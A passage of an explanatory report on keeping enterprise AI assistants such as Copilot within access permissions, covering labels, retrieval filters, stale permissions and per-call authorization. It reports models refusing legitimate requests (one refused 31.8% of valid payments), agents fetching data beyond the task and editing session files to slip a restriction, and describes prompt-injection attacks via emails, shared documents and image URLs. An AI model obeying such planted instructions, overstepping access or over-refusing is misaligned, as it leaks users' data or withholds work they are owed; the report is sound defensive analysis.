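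A label that encrypts a file can also grant users the right to view it without the right to extract its content. According to Microsoft, users with only the viewing right can read the file but cannot use Copilot on it while it is open in an app. Another label setting stops Word, Excel and PowerPoint from sending a file's content to Microsoft's content services, so Copilot cannot access it, according to Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Extends Sensitivity Label Block for Connected Services* (2026).

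If Lee had labelled the restructuring file and the company had a rule to stop Copilot summarising files with that label, Copilot would have refused to summarise it for Dana. It might still have given her a link, because Microsoft's rule blocks the summary but doesn't change who can open the file. Dana could then have opened it in Word.

Even a refusal can reveal that confidential information exists. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros tested the rule with a confidential email about an invented "Project Bunny". Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference to the project but could not disclose the content. An analyst who asks about her future could learn in the same way that there is a confidential file on restructuring. Bertram lists citations, file titles and files that users upload into their own requests among the things that still leak.

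The rules also had gaps. Microsoft says the one for labelled email applies only to messages sent on or after 1 January 2025. It planned to extend protection to labelled Office files on a user's own computer starting in mid-April 2026, according to *DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity‑labeled files* (2026).

### The Copilot Chat fault of February 2026

In early 2026 the second layer failed while the permissions still worked. Microsoft acknowledged that Copilot Chat was summarising emails labelled confidential in users' own Sent Items and Drafts folders, although their companies had rules against it. According to Microsoft 365 for IT Pros, customers reported the fault on 21 January, Microsoft blamed "a code issue" in a notice on 3 February, and a fix was being rolled out by 10 February. The fault seems not to have affected other folders.

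Customers first reported the fault on 21 January, a date that some accounts mistake for its start. TechInformed found no information in public copies of Microsoft's notices about when the defect entered the software, how many customers it affected or how many emails Copilot processed. Administrators could easily have missed it. The writer at Microsoft 365 for IT Pros, an expert on these products, did not notice that the fault had affected his own organisation until a reader's comment alerted him. He also pointed out that Sent Items is an obvious folder to test, since confidential messages end up there when people send them.

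Microsoft replied that nobody saw information they were not already authorised to see, according to Intelligibberish's *Microsoft Copilot Was Reading 'Confidential' Emails for a Month* (2026), a post on an anonymous site. The post argues that this reply misses the purpose of confidentiality labels. The OECD's *Microsoft Copilot AI Bug Exposes Confidential Emails by Bypassing Security Controls* (2026) goes further and describes "privacy breaches", though it is an AI-generated entry in an incident database and does not represent the organisation's official view.

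The fault alone was not a disclosure by the recipient test in the previous section, because the summaries went to the mailbox's owner. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* suggests that whole threads were probably included, with other people's messages in them, but the owner would normally have received those messages too. None of these accounts describes anyone being shown a stranger's email.

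The companies had still lost a protection they had asked for. Suppose Lee has an unsent draft, labelled confidential, that tells the directors which office will close. Lee asks Copilot Chat to write an update for all managers, Copilot takes a sentence from the draft, and Lee skims the result and sends it. Lee would have disclosed the closure, but the company wrote the rule to keep such sentences out of new documents. In Nissenbaum's terms, the summary went to the right recipient, but the terms of the flow were wrong. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros rejects the argument that drafts matter less because their authors have not shared them, on the grounds that "a policy is a policy". Drafts may matter more in one respect, since they contain things that people decided not to send.

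### Sensitive items without labels

Label-based rules don't protect unlabelled files, and someone who forgets to restrict a folder may well forget the label too. Microsoft plans to close part of this gap in Cowork, another of its assistants. Windows Forum's *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails* (2026), published on 3 December, describes a rule that would exclude unlabelled files and emails from Cowork's answers if Microsoft's software had already classified them as sensitive. Microsoft estimates January 2027 for both the preview and the general release. Microsoft (2026) gives an earlier release date, October, for the label-based rules in Cowork.

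Hoitingh (2026), in *Microsoft Purview Ignite 2026*, expects content-based protection to make companies less dependent on labelling everything. He also warns that, until the announced preview arrives, Microsoft's tools do not scan files that users upload or link to in a Copilot request. The dates may change, as Microsoft revised the timeline for *DLP to restrict processing external emails in M365 Copilot and Copilot Chat* in July 2026, and that control is now due for general release in early 2027.

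Even when the new rule arrives, it might not catch Lee's file. These classifiers work best on recognisable patterns, such as payment card numbers. A restructuring plan may contain only job titles, office names and dates, much like an ordinary project plan. The rule would presumably also miss an old file that Microsoft's software had never classified.

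## Applying permissions to retrieval

Suppose Lee has corrected the permissions on the restructuring file so that only the directors and human resources staff can open it. The company's assistant still has to apply those permissions. Permission-aware retrieval passes the model only items that the people receiving the answer may read. Developers can build a separate index for each group of readers, filter a shared index before the search, or filter the results after it. Some developers instead give the model everything and tell it what to withhold, which is not permission-aware retrieval.

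### Separate indexes and filters

If the company keeps Lee's files in an index that only human resources can search, a search on Dana's behalf cannot return them, as long as the software sends her request to the right index. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) rates this separation as strong for the most sensitive kinds of data. However, it duplicates data, because a file that three departments may read has to be in three indexes. In *HoneyBee* (Zhong, Lentz and colleagues, 2025), giving each role in an organisation its own index took 27 times as much storage as a single shared index.

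A shared index avoids the duplication by storing each passage with a list of the users and groups who may read it. Azure AI Search, a Microsoft service that companies use to build their own assistants, can work this way. According to Microsoft's *Query-time ACL and RBAC enforcement in Azure AI Search (preview)*, the application sends Dana's request with a token that identifies her. The service looks up her groups and filters the search so that the results contain only passages whose lists include Dana or one of her groups.

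The filter depends on accurate permission lists and on the application sending the token. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of defences for retrieval systems, reports that one group of defences remained vulnerable when 5% to 10% of documents carried wrong labels. Two preview versions of Azure AI Search in 2025 could return every document in the index if a developer left out the token. Since November 2025, the service has withheld protected documents when the token is missing. If it cannot check permissions at all, it returns an error.

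Filtering after the search is the easiest design to build. The search returns the ten best matches from the whole company, and the software deletes those Dana may not read before calling the model. If the deletion works, the model never receives the restructuring file. But the file has already left the index, so a copy may remain in a log or cache, and a single fault in the filter would send it to the model. Microsoft's *Propagating SharePoint Document Permissions to AI Search and RAG Pipelines* (2026) lists this design among the mistakes to avoid. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* calls it insufficient alone, but uses it as a second check behind an earlier filter.

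### Telling the model to withhold

A developer could skip the filters, put Lee's file in the context, and instruct the model not to reveal it to anyone outside human resources. The model will often comply, but nothing outside it enforces the instruction. Whether it complies depends on everything else in the context, including Dana's wording and any text an outsider has added. Quarkslab's medical assistant followed such an instruction until the tester supplied a web page with a hidden comment.

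The instruction is also unnecessary. To follow it, the model needs information about which passages Dana may not read. If the software has that information, it can remove the passages itself. Otherwise, the model has to guess which ones to withhold.

Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, measured how often models guess wrong in a similar situation. They tested memory systems, which store what an assistant learns for later use. Each system received an old policy that allowed something harmful, such as sending personal data to outside vendors, and a newer policy that forbade it. In the two set-ups that returned the old policy with its revoked status, agents took the harmful action in 43.1% of 1,620 trials. An instruction to disregard superseded facts lowered this only to 37.2%, because nothing in the context showed which policy was the old one. Even GPT-5.5, a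 recent model, took the harmful action in 26.7% of trials with that instruction. When the researchers filtered out revoked records before the agent read them, the rate fell to zero. The experiment concerned outdated facts rather than reading rights, but it compared the same two remedies, instructing the model and filtering what it reads.

Models do no better when developers give them the permission rules and ask them to decide. In tests on database questions, *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025) found that models that leaked less tended to refuse legitimate requests, while those that answered more freely risked revealing data outside the user's role. *ARBITER* (2025), a filter that uses AI to enforce roles, was right 85% of the time on synthetic data, and its developers did not yet consider it ready for deployment. Some of its errors would expose a document, and others would withhold one the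 user needs. Such a filter might help as an extra layer behind a fixed check.

### Ten search results for Dana

Filtering before the search and filtering after it would seem to give Dana the same answer, but they usually don't. Suppose she may read 2% of the passages in the company's index, and that her permission to read a passage has nothing to do with how well it matches her request. If the search returns the ten best matches and the filter then removes those she may not read, it keeps on average

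10 × 0.02 = 0.2 passages.

Each passage has a 98% chance of removal, so the chance that all ten disappear is

0.98^10 ≈ 0.82.

In 82% of her searches, the assistant would have no passages to answer from, even if the index held hundreds of useful ones that she is allowed to read.

The search could fetch more results to make up for the losses. *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing* (Han, Chakraborty and Mehrotra, 2026) defines an inflation factor, which is the number of passages in an index divided by the number the user may read. Dana's is 50, so the search has to fetch 500 passages to keep ten on average. It also has to examine more candidates. The list of candidates is usually five to ten times as long as the list of results, so Dana's would grow from 50–100 entries to 2,500–5,000. Even then, about 46% of her searches would end with fewer than ten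 passages.

If the system filters first, the search ranks only the 2% of passages that Dana may read and returns the ten best. In an index of 100,000 passages, that leaves 2,000, perhaps few enough for the software to compare her request with every one. Han and colleagues found that for small sets, comparing every passage is faster than using the shortcuts that large indexes need.

In practice, permission and relevance are usually related. Dana mostly asks about her own team's work, which she may read, so filtering last would serve her better than these figures suggest. It would do worse if she asked about pay, because the best matches are probably all in Lee's files. A director who may read 90% of the index would keep nine of ten results on average and hardly notice the difference. For such broad access, Han and colleagues recommend searching a single shared index and filtering the results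 afterwards, because this uses fewer resources.

An organisation can also compromise between one index and many. Zhong and colleagues built a system that copies some passages into several overlapping indexes, chosen to suit the organisation's roles. It answered up to six times faster than searching a shared index and filtering the results afterwards, and needed only 1.4 times the storage.

### What missing answers reveal

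A filter applied after the search can leak information about the documents it removes. Suppose the application shows how many documents matched before filtering. Dana searches for "Leeds redundancies" and sees 14 matches, none of which she may open. She then searches for "Oslo redundancies" and sees no matches. She can reasonably guess, without opening any of Lee's files, that redundancies are being considered in Leeds rather than Oslo.

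Hiding the count does not entirely solve this. Dana knows that her own notes mention the Leeds office, so if a search for it returns nothing, she can infer that ten passages she isn't allowed to read matched better. Filtering first removes both clues, because the count and the ranking then depend only on files she can read.

A refusal can give something away through its wording, as Copilot's reply about "Project Bunny" did. *Harness-MU* (2026), a design for assistants that serve several people at once, gives its model examples of explanations to avoid, including one that names the only person with access and another that mentions a list of authorised users. The preferred response is a polite refusal with an offer to discuss something harmless. A model that never received the file cannot make this mistake, but Dana then cannot tell whether the file doesn't exist or she isn't allowed to see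 it, so she won't know to ask for access if she needs it for her job.

### Stale permissions

A shared index usually holds a copy of each file's permissions, which can be out of date. If the software refreshes the copy every T hours and Lee removes Dana's access at a random moment, the old permission stays in the index for T/2 hours on average and T hours at worst, plus the time the refresh takes. With the hourly refresh that OpenAI uses for Google Drive, the average is 30 minutes.

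The delay was longer for the connectors that bring data from other software into Copilot. According to Microsoft 365 Roadmap's *Support permission sync missed in incremental crawl* (2025), these connectors used to refresh permissions only when they re-read the entire source, by default once a day for most connectors. This allowed an average delay of 12 hours. Microsoft has since launched more frequent updates. Microsoft says in its guide to the Dynamics 365 connector that the quicker updates between full readings skip deletions as well as permission changes, so a deleted item can stay in the index.

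Sometimes the refresh misses a change altogether. Lee's file originally inherited its permissions from the human resources site, so an administrator might naturally try to fix the problem by removing all staff from the site. If the assistant is built on Azure AI Search, that change may never reach the index. Microsoft says its indexing software, also in preview, detects permission changes on a file that has its own permissions, but not on a site or folder from which files inherit them. An administrator has to request a fresh copy. Until then, the assistant could still quote the file to Dana even though she could no longer open it in SharePoint.

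Removing Dana from a group should take effect sooner, because the service looks up her groups when she searches, whereas the lists stored with each passage can go stale. Microsoft offers a different connection that queries SharePoint directly and so applies its current permissions and labels. A company could also search with the copied permissions and then filter the ten results against the live ones, removing any that Dana can no longer open.

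Microsoft describes a customer with many highly sensitive documents that knowingly accepted a limited delay in updating permissions. This may be reasonable when an employee changes teams. It is harder to justify when the company is about to dismiss someone, because Lee would want that person's access to end immediately. Microsoft suggests having SharePoint trigger an update whenever permissions change, instead of waiting for the next scheduled one.

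*ConfusedPilot* (RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated a related delay in Copilot itself. The researchers filled a SharePoint site with test documents, deleted one, and repeated the same question until the answer changed. Copilot kept answering from the deleted document for about 164 seconds. When they deleted only the relevant text from the file, Copilot kept using that text for about 183 seconds. They attributed the delay to periodic indexing and caching.

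Even three minutes can matter when a mistake is quickly corrected. *ConfusedPilot* describes an owner who accidentally shares a confidential file and withdraws access before anyone opens it. Ordinarily nothing would leak, but if Copilot had indexed the file in the meantime, it might still reveal the contents. The researchers timed deletions rather than this case, and their measurements are now more than two years old.

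It is better to track changing permissions with ordinary software than with a model. *ResidualAuth* (2026) gave models a series of grants, revocations and expiries and tested whether they could identify what was still allowed. After an expiry, the model Qwen3.6 passed 14 of 32 paired tests using a memory it had kept itself, and all 32 using an exact ledger. After a revocation, it passed 24 with its own memory and all 32 with the ledger. Another model, Gemma 4, scored 28 either way in one comparison, so the benefit varies, but the ledger never did worse in these comparisons.

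### Data made from restricted files

Correct permissions on a file do not automatically protect data derived from it, such as a search index. The index represents each passage as a vector, called an embedding. An attacker who obtains an embedding can sometimes reconstruct much of the original text, even though the embedding looks meaningless. The index therefore needs the same protection as the files. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes encryption that preserves the distances between vectors so that searches still work, and reports that such protections commonly reduce usefulness, speed or search quality.

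The survey also covers indexes that store links between related items, which a search can then follow. The software has to check permissions at every step. Otherwise a search could start from Dana's team budget, which she is allowed to read, and follow a link to the restructuring file.

Cached answers need similar care. Suppose Lee asks, "What changes in February?", and the system saves the answer to reply faster next time. If Dana asks the same question, she must not receive Lee's answer. The system can keep a separate cache for each person, or record which files an answer used and check Dana's permissions on all of them.

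Summaries are harder to control because people save them as ordinary files. If Lee asks for a briefing on the restructuring and saves it in a folder open to all staff, the briefing normally takes its permissions from the folder rather than from the files it summarises. Dana's assistant can then find it, even though every permission check works as designed. RoyChowdhury and colleagues describe false information spreading in a similar way. One employee plants a false sales report, a colleague copies Copilot's answer into a new document, and the false figures remain available to Copilot after the first employee deletes the report.

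A safe rule would let someone read a summary only if they may read every file used to write it. Lee's briefing might draw on the restructuring file, which is open to directors and human resources, and the salary spreadsheet, which is open to human resources and finance. Under this rule, only human resources could read the briefing. The rule is strict enough to shut out the directors even if the assistant had used the spreadsheet only to check how to spell a name.

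An assistant's memory raises the same problem. *MuPPET* (2026) tests privacy in group conversations by giving an assistant one person's private memory and placing the assistant in a chat with that person's colleagues. At Dana's company, Lee's assistant might remember the February date from an earlier conversation and mention it when Dana asks the group about holiday cover. Correcting the permissions on the restructuring file would not remove the date from the assistant's memory, and the software has no permission list to check unless the memory records where the date came from.

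The five memory systems that Shen and colleagues tested were unreliable even at excluding facts that their owners had replaced. Some did not record that a fact had changed when they had to infer the change from ordinary text. Zep recorded the change but did not pass that information to the application, which therefore could not filter out the old fact. Another system, mem0, had a working filter for facts explicitly marked as expired. When the researchers switched that filter off, 39 of 81 otherwise identical cases went from safe to unsafe.

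### When several people receive the answer

So far Dana has been the only reader. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control*, by Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues at Microsoft (2025), argues that an assistant should use an item only if everyone involved in the interaction may read it. They developed the rule in response to three ways data can leak.

The first leak involves fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a company's own documents. If those documents include human resources records, an employee who is not allowed to open them may learn their contents by asking the model, perhaps by accident. A filter cannot remove a document from a trained model for one user, because what the model learned from it is spread across the numbers that make up the model. Developers can delete personal details before training or screen the answers afterwards, but neither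 method reliably catches a paraphrased business plan. Differential privacy guarantees a mathematical limit on how much any one record can affect a model, but the paper argues that extending this guarantee to a large body of related records would make the model useless.

The second leak is by email. Bob asks Alice to suggest a day to meet and hides an instruction in the message telling her assistant to look up a project's revenue in millions and use that number as the day of the month. The assistant finds $7 million and drafts a reply suggesting 7 May. Alice reads the draft, sees nothing wrong and sends it. A filter that scans outgoing messages for revenue figures would probably not flag it either. The paper gives no success rate for this attack. A date can carry only a small number, but Bob can repeat the attack to get more information.

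Shared documents allow a similar attack. Bob hides an instruction in a document that he and Alice are writing together. When Alice asks her assistant to improve the text, it follows the instruction and adds information from files that only she may read. Bob can then read that information in the new version.

To state the rule exactly, let acc(p) be the set of items that person p may read. For participants p₁ to pₙ, the assistant may use only

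acc(p₁) ∩ acc(p₂) ∩ … ∩ acc(pₙ),

the items that appear in every set. Suppose Lee, Dana and a colleague from finance ask an assistant to prepare notes for a meeting about staffing. Lee may read {1,2,3,4}, Dana {2,3,5} and the colleague {2,4,5}.

| Item | Lee | Dana | Finance colleague | May the assistant use it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Restructuring file | Yes | No | No | No |
| 2. Leave policy | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
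| 3. Dana's performance review | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| 4. Salary spreadsheet | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| 5. Q1 plan | No | Yes | Yes | No |

Only item 2, the leave policy, is left. The assistant leaks nothing, but staffing notes based only on that policy are not much help. Adding a participant can never increase the material the assistant may use, so in a large group that material tends towards what the whole company can already read. The three colleagues might do better with separate, private answers.

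The rule is even stricter when someone outside the company takes part. If Dana asks for a reply to the supplier, the assistant may use their past correspondence but not the Q1 plan, which the supplier is not allowed to read. Hidden instructions in the supplier's email then cannot make the assistant reveal the target price, because the price never enters its context. The assistant also could not use a model fine-tuned on company documents that the supplier is not allowed to read. Bhatt and colleagues say it should fall back to a general public model.

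They also allow an exception when the user consents. If Alice reviews each draft, the assistant can ask her permission to use an item that Bob may not read. If it sends replies without review, it has to leave the item out. Consent makes the assistant more useful but weakens the protection. For example, if Dana approved using the Q1 plan for its delivery dates, the target price would enter the context too.

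### The rule in Copilot Tuning

For fine-tuning, the rule means that a person may use a model only if they may read every document in its training data. Microsoft applies it in Copilot Tuning, a product for training models on a company's own files. If an administrator has already chosen the users, the software keeps only the documents that all of them may read. If not, it chooses users and documents together. Bhatt and colleagues score each combination by multiplying the number of users by the number of documents. Finding the best combination exactly is impractical in a large company, so their method tries each distinct access list as a starting point and keeps the combination with the highest score.

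In the staffing example, a model for Lee alone could learn from four documents and would score 1 × 4 = 4. A model for Lee and Dana could learn from items 2 and 3 and would score 2 × 2 = 4, as would a model for either of the other pairs. A model for all three could learn only from the leave policy and would score 3 × 1 = 3. A model with more data for one person therefore scores the same as a model with less data for two. Setting a minimum number of users would rule out the model for Lee alone, but someone still has to decide which pair needs a model most.

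According to Microsoft, an administrator or model maker picks the groups that will use the model. The product then leaves out files that those groups cannot access, and suggests other groups that would allow it to include more files. It is still in early access and limited to customers with at least 5,000 Copilot licences.

The protection is strongest on the day of training. Microsoft says Copilot Tuning trains on a snapshot of the files, with the permissions they had when it was taken. If Lee later removes Dana's team from one of the files, the snapshot doesn't change and the model still contains what it learned. Data loss prevention rules on the original files don't apply to the snapshot. The agent's owner can also change who may use it at any time, which could break the rule unless the software checks the new users against the old permissions. Deleting the agent deletes the model and the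 snapshot, so the sure remedy is to delete the agent and train another. Bhatt and colleagues list changing and incorrect permissions as problems for future work.

### Summaries that people forward

The participant rule can protect an answer only from people identified to the software when it writes the answer. Dana might ask for a private summary of her performance review and the Q1 plan, and later forward it to the colleague from finance, who is allowed to read the plan but not the review. By then the assistant has finished its work, and the mail program has no record of the summary's sources.

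Group chats have the same gap. An assistant might post an answer that all twelve members of a channel are allowed to read, and a thirteenth person who joins the next month could scroll back and read it too. To prevent this, the chat program would have to store a list of the answer's sources and check a person's access to them each time that person opens the message. The answer would then disappear for anyone who lacks access to even one source, including existing members who lose access later.

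Companies have faced this risk for as long as employees have been able to copy and paste. Dana is also entitled to show a colleague her own review. For most summaries, a warning that names the restricted source before she forwards it would probably be enough, since she might otherwise miss the source and can still decide whether to share. A block may be justified for the restructuring file, because one careless forward could expose it to the whole company. The labels that Copilot's answers inherit can support either a warning or a block.

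### What a perfect filter leaves open

Suppose every permission is correct and current, and the filter never fails. Then, when Dana asks a question for herself, every item x that reaches the model is one for which the pair (Dana, x) is in R, the set of permitted accesses. The assistant can no longer show her a file she isn't allowed to read, which eliminates the excess-access case.

The supplier's attack can still succeed because Dana is allowed to read both the supplier's email and the Q1 plan. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) observes that ordinary permission rules do little to constrain a model once it has the text.

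The participant rule blocks the attack when the supplier is a known recipient of the reply. But Dana might ask for a summary that only she will read, and the supplier's email might contain an instruction to put the target price in an image address. The price would then reach the supplier, who is not a participant. The software could count the author of every retrieved email as a participant, but then Dana could never get a summary that combines the supplier's email with anything the supplier may not read.

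## Who decides whether a request is allowed

Permission-aware retrieval controls what Dana's assistant reads. If the assistant can also send messages or make payments, something has to decide whether to allow each action. The model acts by writing a tool call, which names a tool and gives it values called arguments, such as the recipient and message for an email. Other software then runs the call.

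Suppose Dana's job includes paying approved suppliers' invoices of up to $5,000. One approved supplier emails her an invoice for $4,200, but a thief has broken into the supplier's mailbox and added a hidden line to the email, saying that the supplier has changed banks and giving an account number ending in 999. The finance team has verified only an account ending in 001. Dana asks her assistant to pay the invoice, and the model proposes paying $4,200 to the account ending in 999.

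### One payment and three ways to check it

The company could leave the decision to the model, with a standing instruction to pay only verified accounts. A good model would probably check the account and decline to pay. But the thief's line is in the same context as the instruction, and if it misleads the model, nothing else prevents the payment.

The developer could instead limit the assistant to a list of tools. This blocks actions outside the assistant's job, such as deleting the Q1 plan. But Dana's assistant needs the payment tool, so the list also allows the payment to the attacker's account, as in Alhindi's tests. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) likewise distinguishes between the tools an agent can call and what it has authority to do with them.

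In per-call authorization, ordinary software outside the model applies a fixed check to each tool call, including its actual values, before the call runs. Here, the software compares the account number with the finance team's register, finds no match and refuses the call. The email's wording makes no difference because the email cannot change the register. According to *One Policy, Four Interception Points* (2026), such a check typically receives the caller's identity and role, the tool, its arguments, any destination, and counts of recent calls. The paper's example rules limit a role to two named tools, cap a search at 100 results, and allow three calls a minute.

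| Proposed call | Model's judgement | List of tools | Per-call authorization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay $4,200 to account 001 | Probably allows | Allows | Allows |
| Pay $4,200 to account 999 | May allow or refuse | Allows | Refuses |
| Delete the Q1 plan | May allow or refuse | Refuses | Refuses |
| Pay $4,200 to account 001 for goods that never arrived | May notice the problem | Allows | Allows, unless a rule checks the delivery record |

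### How well models judge for themselves

*DEPUTYBENCH* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) tested how well models make these decisions on their own. Each task has two versions, called worlds, in which someone makes the same request of an AI agent. One fact in the company's records differs between the two worlds, so the request is authorised in one and unauthorised in the other. The agent has more access than the person asking, so the benchmark tests the excess-access case.

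In one example, an employee asks the agent to pay an invoice to a new recipient. Company policy requires the recipient to be verified first, and the agent may open the confidential record containing their bank details only if verification succeeded. To pass the pair, the agent must complete the payment in the world where verification succeeded, and neither pay nor open the record in the world where it did not. An agent that always refuses or always complies fails every pair, while one that tossed a coin in each world would pass a quarter of them.

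GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest success rate of 11 model configurations on 100 tasks, at 59.8%. Gemini 4 Neon effectively tied it at 59.3%, and the weakest model scored 10.3%.

The models rarely misjudged evidence they had already gathered. Of 1,115 violations in the unauthorised worlds, 78.3% were reads of protected records before the model had checked whether it was allowed to open them. Another 12.4% were writes, such as payments, made without enough evidence, and only 9.3% were wrong decisions made after gathering enough. These shares partly reflect the choice of tasks, since 42 of the 100 tasks restricted reading.

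The two leading model families failed in opposite ways. In test scenarios where the request was not allowed, the two Gemini 4 models never made a prohibited payment or disclosure, but they opened protected records too early in about a third of cases. They often requested the policy and the confidential record at the same time, then read the policy and correctly refused the request. The two GPT-6.2 models usually read the policy first and seldom opened a record too early. However, Astra refused or put off 31.8% of legitimate requests and the cheaper Sol 45.2%, often because they stopped searching before they reached the deciding record. Astra scored 72.2% on tasks that restricted reading and 50.9% on the others, while Neon scored 10.3% and 94.8%.

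Reading a confidential record early is less serious than paying a thief, but it puts the record in the context, where it could end up in a later answer. Zhao and Lin acknowledge that counting early reads as violations is a value judgement. Neon would have scored 92.7% if they had not counted them.

In DeputyBench, the company's systems carried out every call, even those the rules prohibited. If they had refused the early reads, Neon would probably have scored close to 92.7%, because it made the right decision afterwards. Astra would have gained only about five points, since blocking prohibited calls does not make an overcautious agent pay a legitimate invoice.

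Zhao and Lin also tested whether the models were unable to apply the rules or just failed to recall them in time. They wrote a separate set of 24 tasks and fixed it before running any model. On the 12 tasks that restricted reading, four models scored between 30.6% and 86.1% unaided. When given a checklist of about sixty words, which named the policy and the conditions to confirm but didn't reveal whether those conditions held, they scored between 97.2% and 100%.

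So the models could apply the rules once they knew which ones mattered. But someone would have to write a checklist for each kind of task, and Zhao and Lin did not test a general reminder to check permission first. Across all 24 tasks, only one of the four models had a gain that remained statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

The 59.8% is also a poor estimate of everyday performance. Zhao and Lin used trial runs with models to choose the 100 tasks and make them harder, and they replaced five after seeing results. None of the tasks included injected instructions, so the scores don't measure the risk from an email like the thief's.

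### Checks that frameworks leave to developers

Developers often build assistants with a framework, a library that passes the model's tool calls to the tools. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) audited the public code of LangChain, LangGraph (its companion), LlamaIndex, and Stripe's toolkit for connecting agents to its payment service. The title's "capability gates" are lists of tools, not capabilities in Hardy's sense.

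All of them let a developer restrict which tools the model can call, but by default none checks whether the company has authorised the values in a call before running it. LangChain usually checks that the arguments have the right form, but that check would not catch a call that used account 999 instead of account 001, because both numbers have the same form. Stripe's toolkit passes on the amount, currency and customer that the model supplies, within the broad limits of the company's access key.

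Developers can add the missing check themselves, and Mellafe Zuvic does not describe its absence as a software vulnerability. The audit did not cover Stripe's own servers, which may check more. *Delegation Without Trust* reached a similar conclusion after running LangGraph and inspecting the code of two other frameworks, CrewAI and AutoGen. It found partial protection in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting assistants to tools, whose authorization rules prevent a program from using one server's access token at another. Its authors work for VotalAI, which sells this kind of protection.

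Mellafe Zuvic also built a check called ScopeGate, which puts each call through five stages. Dana's payment would go through them as follows:

1. Scope: ScopeGate looks for the tool in the company's policy. The payment tool is there, so the call continues.
2. Authorization: it compares restricted values with lists of approved ones. Account 999 is not on the list, so ScopeGate refuses the payment here.
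3. Money ceiling: if the call had named account 001 but asked for $42,000, it would fail at this stage because Dana's limit is $5,000.
4. Idempotency: a payment needs a trusted key that identifies it, so that a repeated request does not pay the same invoice twice. ScopeGate refuses a call without one.
5. Default deny: ScopeGate allows only calls that pass every earlier stage, and treats any error as a refusal.

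Persuasive wording has no effect on such a check, so tests of it mostly look for mistakes in the code. Mellafe Zuvic found one in an early version of ScopeGate, which allowed a payment whose amount was "NaN", a value meaning "not a number". Computers treat "NaN is greater than 5,000" as false, so the amount did not appear to exceed the ceiling. After the repair, ScopeGate allowed none of 48 fixed attacks, which included account names with look-alike letters. An AI attacker then made 40 attempts and was told the reason for each refusal. ScopeGate allowed none of the 29 that were unauthorised calls. In a separate test it allowed all ten legitimate calls, but ten is too few to show how often it would obstruct real work.

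The protection depends on who maintains the list of approved accounts. Mellafe Zuvic requires that no part of the policy come from a model's output, even indirectly. If Dana's assistant could update the supplier register from emails, the thief could use the same message to add account 999 and then request the payment.

The need for such a check varies greatly between models. In a companion test of 27 models, Mellafe Zuvic planted instructions that presented a dangerous action as part of the user's task. On average, the 12 cheaper models attempted the action 60.3% of the time, and the 15 flagship models 18.9%. Individual models ranged from never attempting it to always attempting it. A company that chooses a cheap model to handle thousands of routine emails may therefore face more risk from each email, on top of the high volume. The test measured attempts in a sandbox, not successful thefts,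 and the figures come from one author who used their own attack texts. Newer flagship models have appeared since the test in June 2026.

ScopeGate does not control the text an assistant shows its user, so it would not stop a hidden instruction from leaking the target price through an image URL.

### Why the model should not say whose data to fetch

A per-call check must also determine whose data the assistant may fetch, and it should not rely on the model for this. Quarkslab's fix for its medical assistant compares the patient number with the signed-in user. This works when each patient may see only one record, but Baig and colleagues showed why it can fail when a user may see several.

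In one experiment, agents used software that serves many hotels. The user could access three hotels but was working on only one. The agent's tool for fetching reservations required a hotel number, and the server checked that the user had access to that hotel. In 41 trials, the request also included another hotel's figures, supposedly for a comparison. Agents tried to fetch them in 26 trials, and the server supplied them every time. The check worked correctly, because the user had access to all three hotels, but it had no way to detect which hotel the current task was about.

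The comparison could have been legitimate, but the same tool also answered requests from obvious attacks, some disguised as system commands and others hidden in a guest's note. Agents disclosed another hotel's data in 46 of 132 trials of these attacks.

As a remedy, Baig and colleagues removed the hotel number from the tool. The server instead takes the hotel from the login session, so no tool call can name a different one. In their test, some agents could edit the file that held the session details, and agents got around the restriction in 12 of 56 trials by changing which session details were in use. The session therefore needs protection too, which the full design provides with a cryptographic signature that an agent cannot forge.

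An instruction not to fetch other hotels' data also worked, with no leaks in 33 trials. But 33 trials cannot rule out a true leak rate of up to about 10%, and the result may not carry over to another model. For example, GPT-5.4 mini obeyed a fake system command in all 18 trials, whereas three GPT-5.6 models obeyed it in none of 15. Changing the model could therefore change how well the instruction protects data, but it would not affect the protection that comes from removing the number and signing the session.

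Dana might have access to the contracts of six suppliers. If her assistant's tool accepts a supplier's name, one supplier could send an email instructing the assistant to look up a rival's prices. A check of Dana's permissions would allow the lookup, because her login covers all six suppliers. The company could prevent this by having her choose a supplier from a menu before she starts and limiting the session to that supplier. To compare two suppliers, she would have to select both, and the risk would return for that session.

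### When one agent passes work to another

Some assistants divide a task among several agents, which may not pass on the limits of the original request. Surapani and colleagues describe a user who asks a coordinating agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, which requires only reading. One of the emails contains a payment request, and the coordinator passes this to a finance agent without saying that the user authorised only reading. The finance agent then uses its valid credential to make the payment. The payment service can verify the credential, but not whether the request came from an email or whether the user wanted only a summary.

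Each program in this chain proved its identity correctly. The finance agent went wrong by using all its own rights for a user who had delegated fewer. If D is the set of rights the user delegated and F is the set the finance agent holds, it should use only the rights in both, D ∩ F. In this example,

{read invoices} ∩ {read invoices, make payments} = {read invoices},

so a check would refuse the payment. The finance agent could still pay an invoice for someone whose request included payment.

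Each request has to include its permission limits in a form the next program can verify. *AGENTCAP* (2026) uses a token that covers one approved action on one resource, for a particular agent and session, with a time limit and a maximum number of calls. When a second agent presents a token, a gateway checks that the token derives from one issued by the company's policy software.

*Delegation Without Trust* tested a similar system, which issues a narrower, short-lived token each time one agent passes work to another. In 2,000 simulated cases, a compromised agent could take an average of 1.5 actions. When all agents shared one broad credential, a compromised agent could take all 8,100 actions in the simulated environment. The 8,100 figure is a worst case because the shared credential was designed to cover everything. The 1.5 average is more informative because it depended on the agents' subtasks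 rather than the size of the company's systems.

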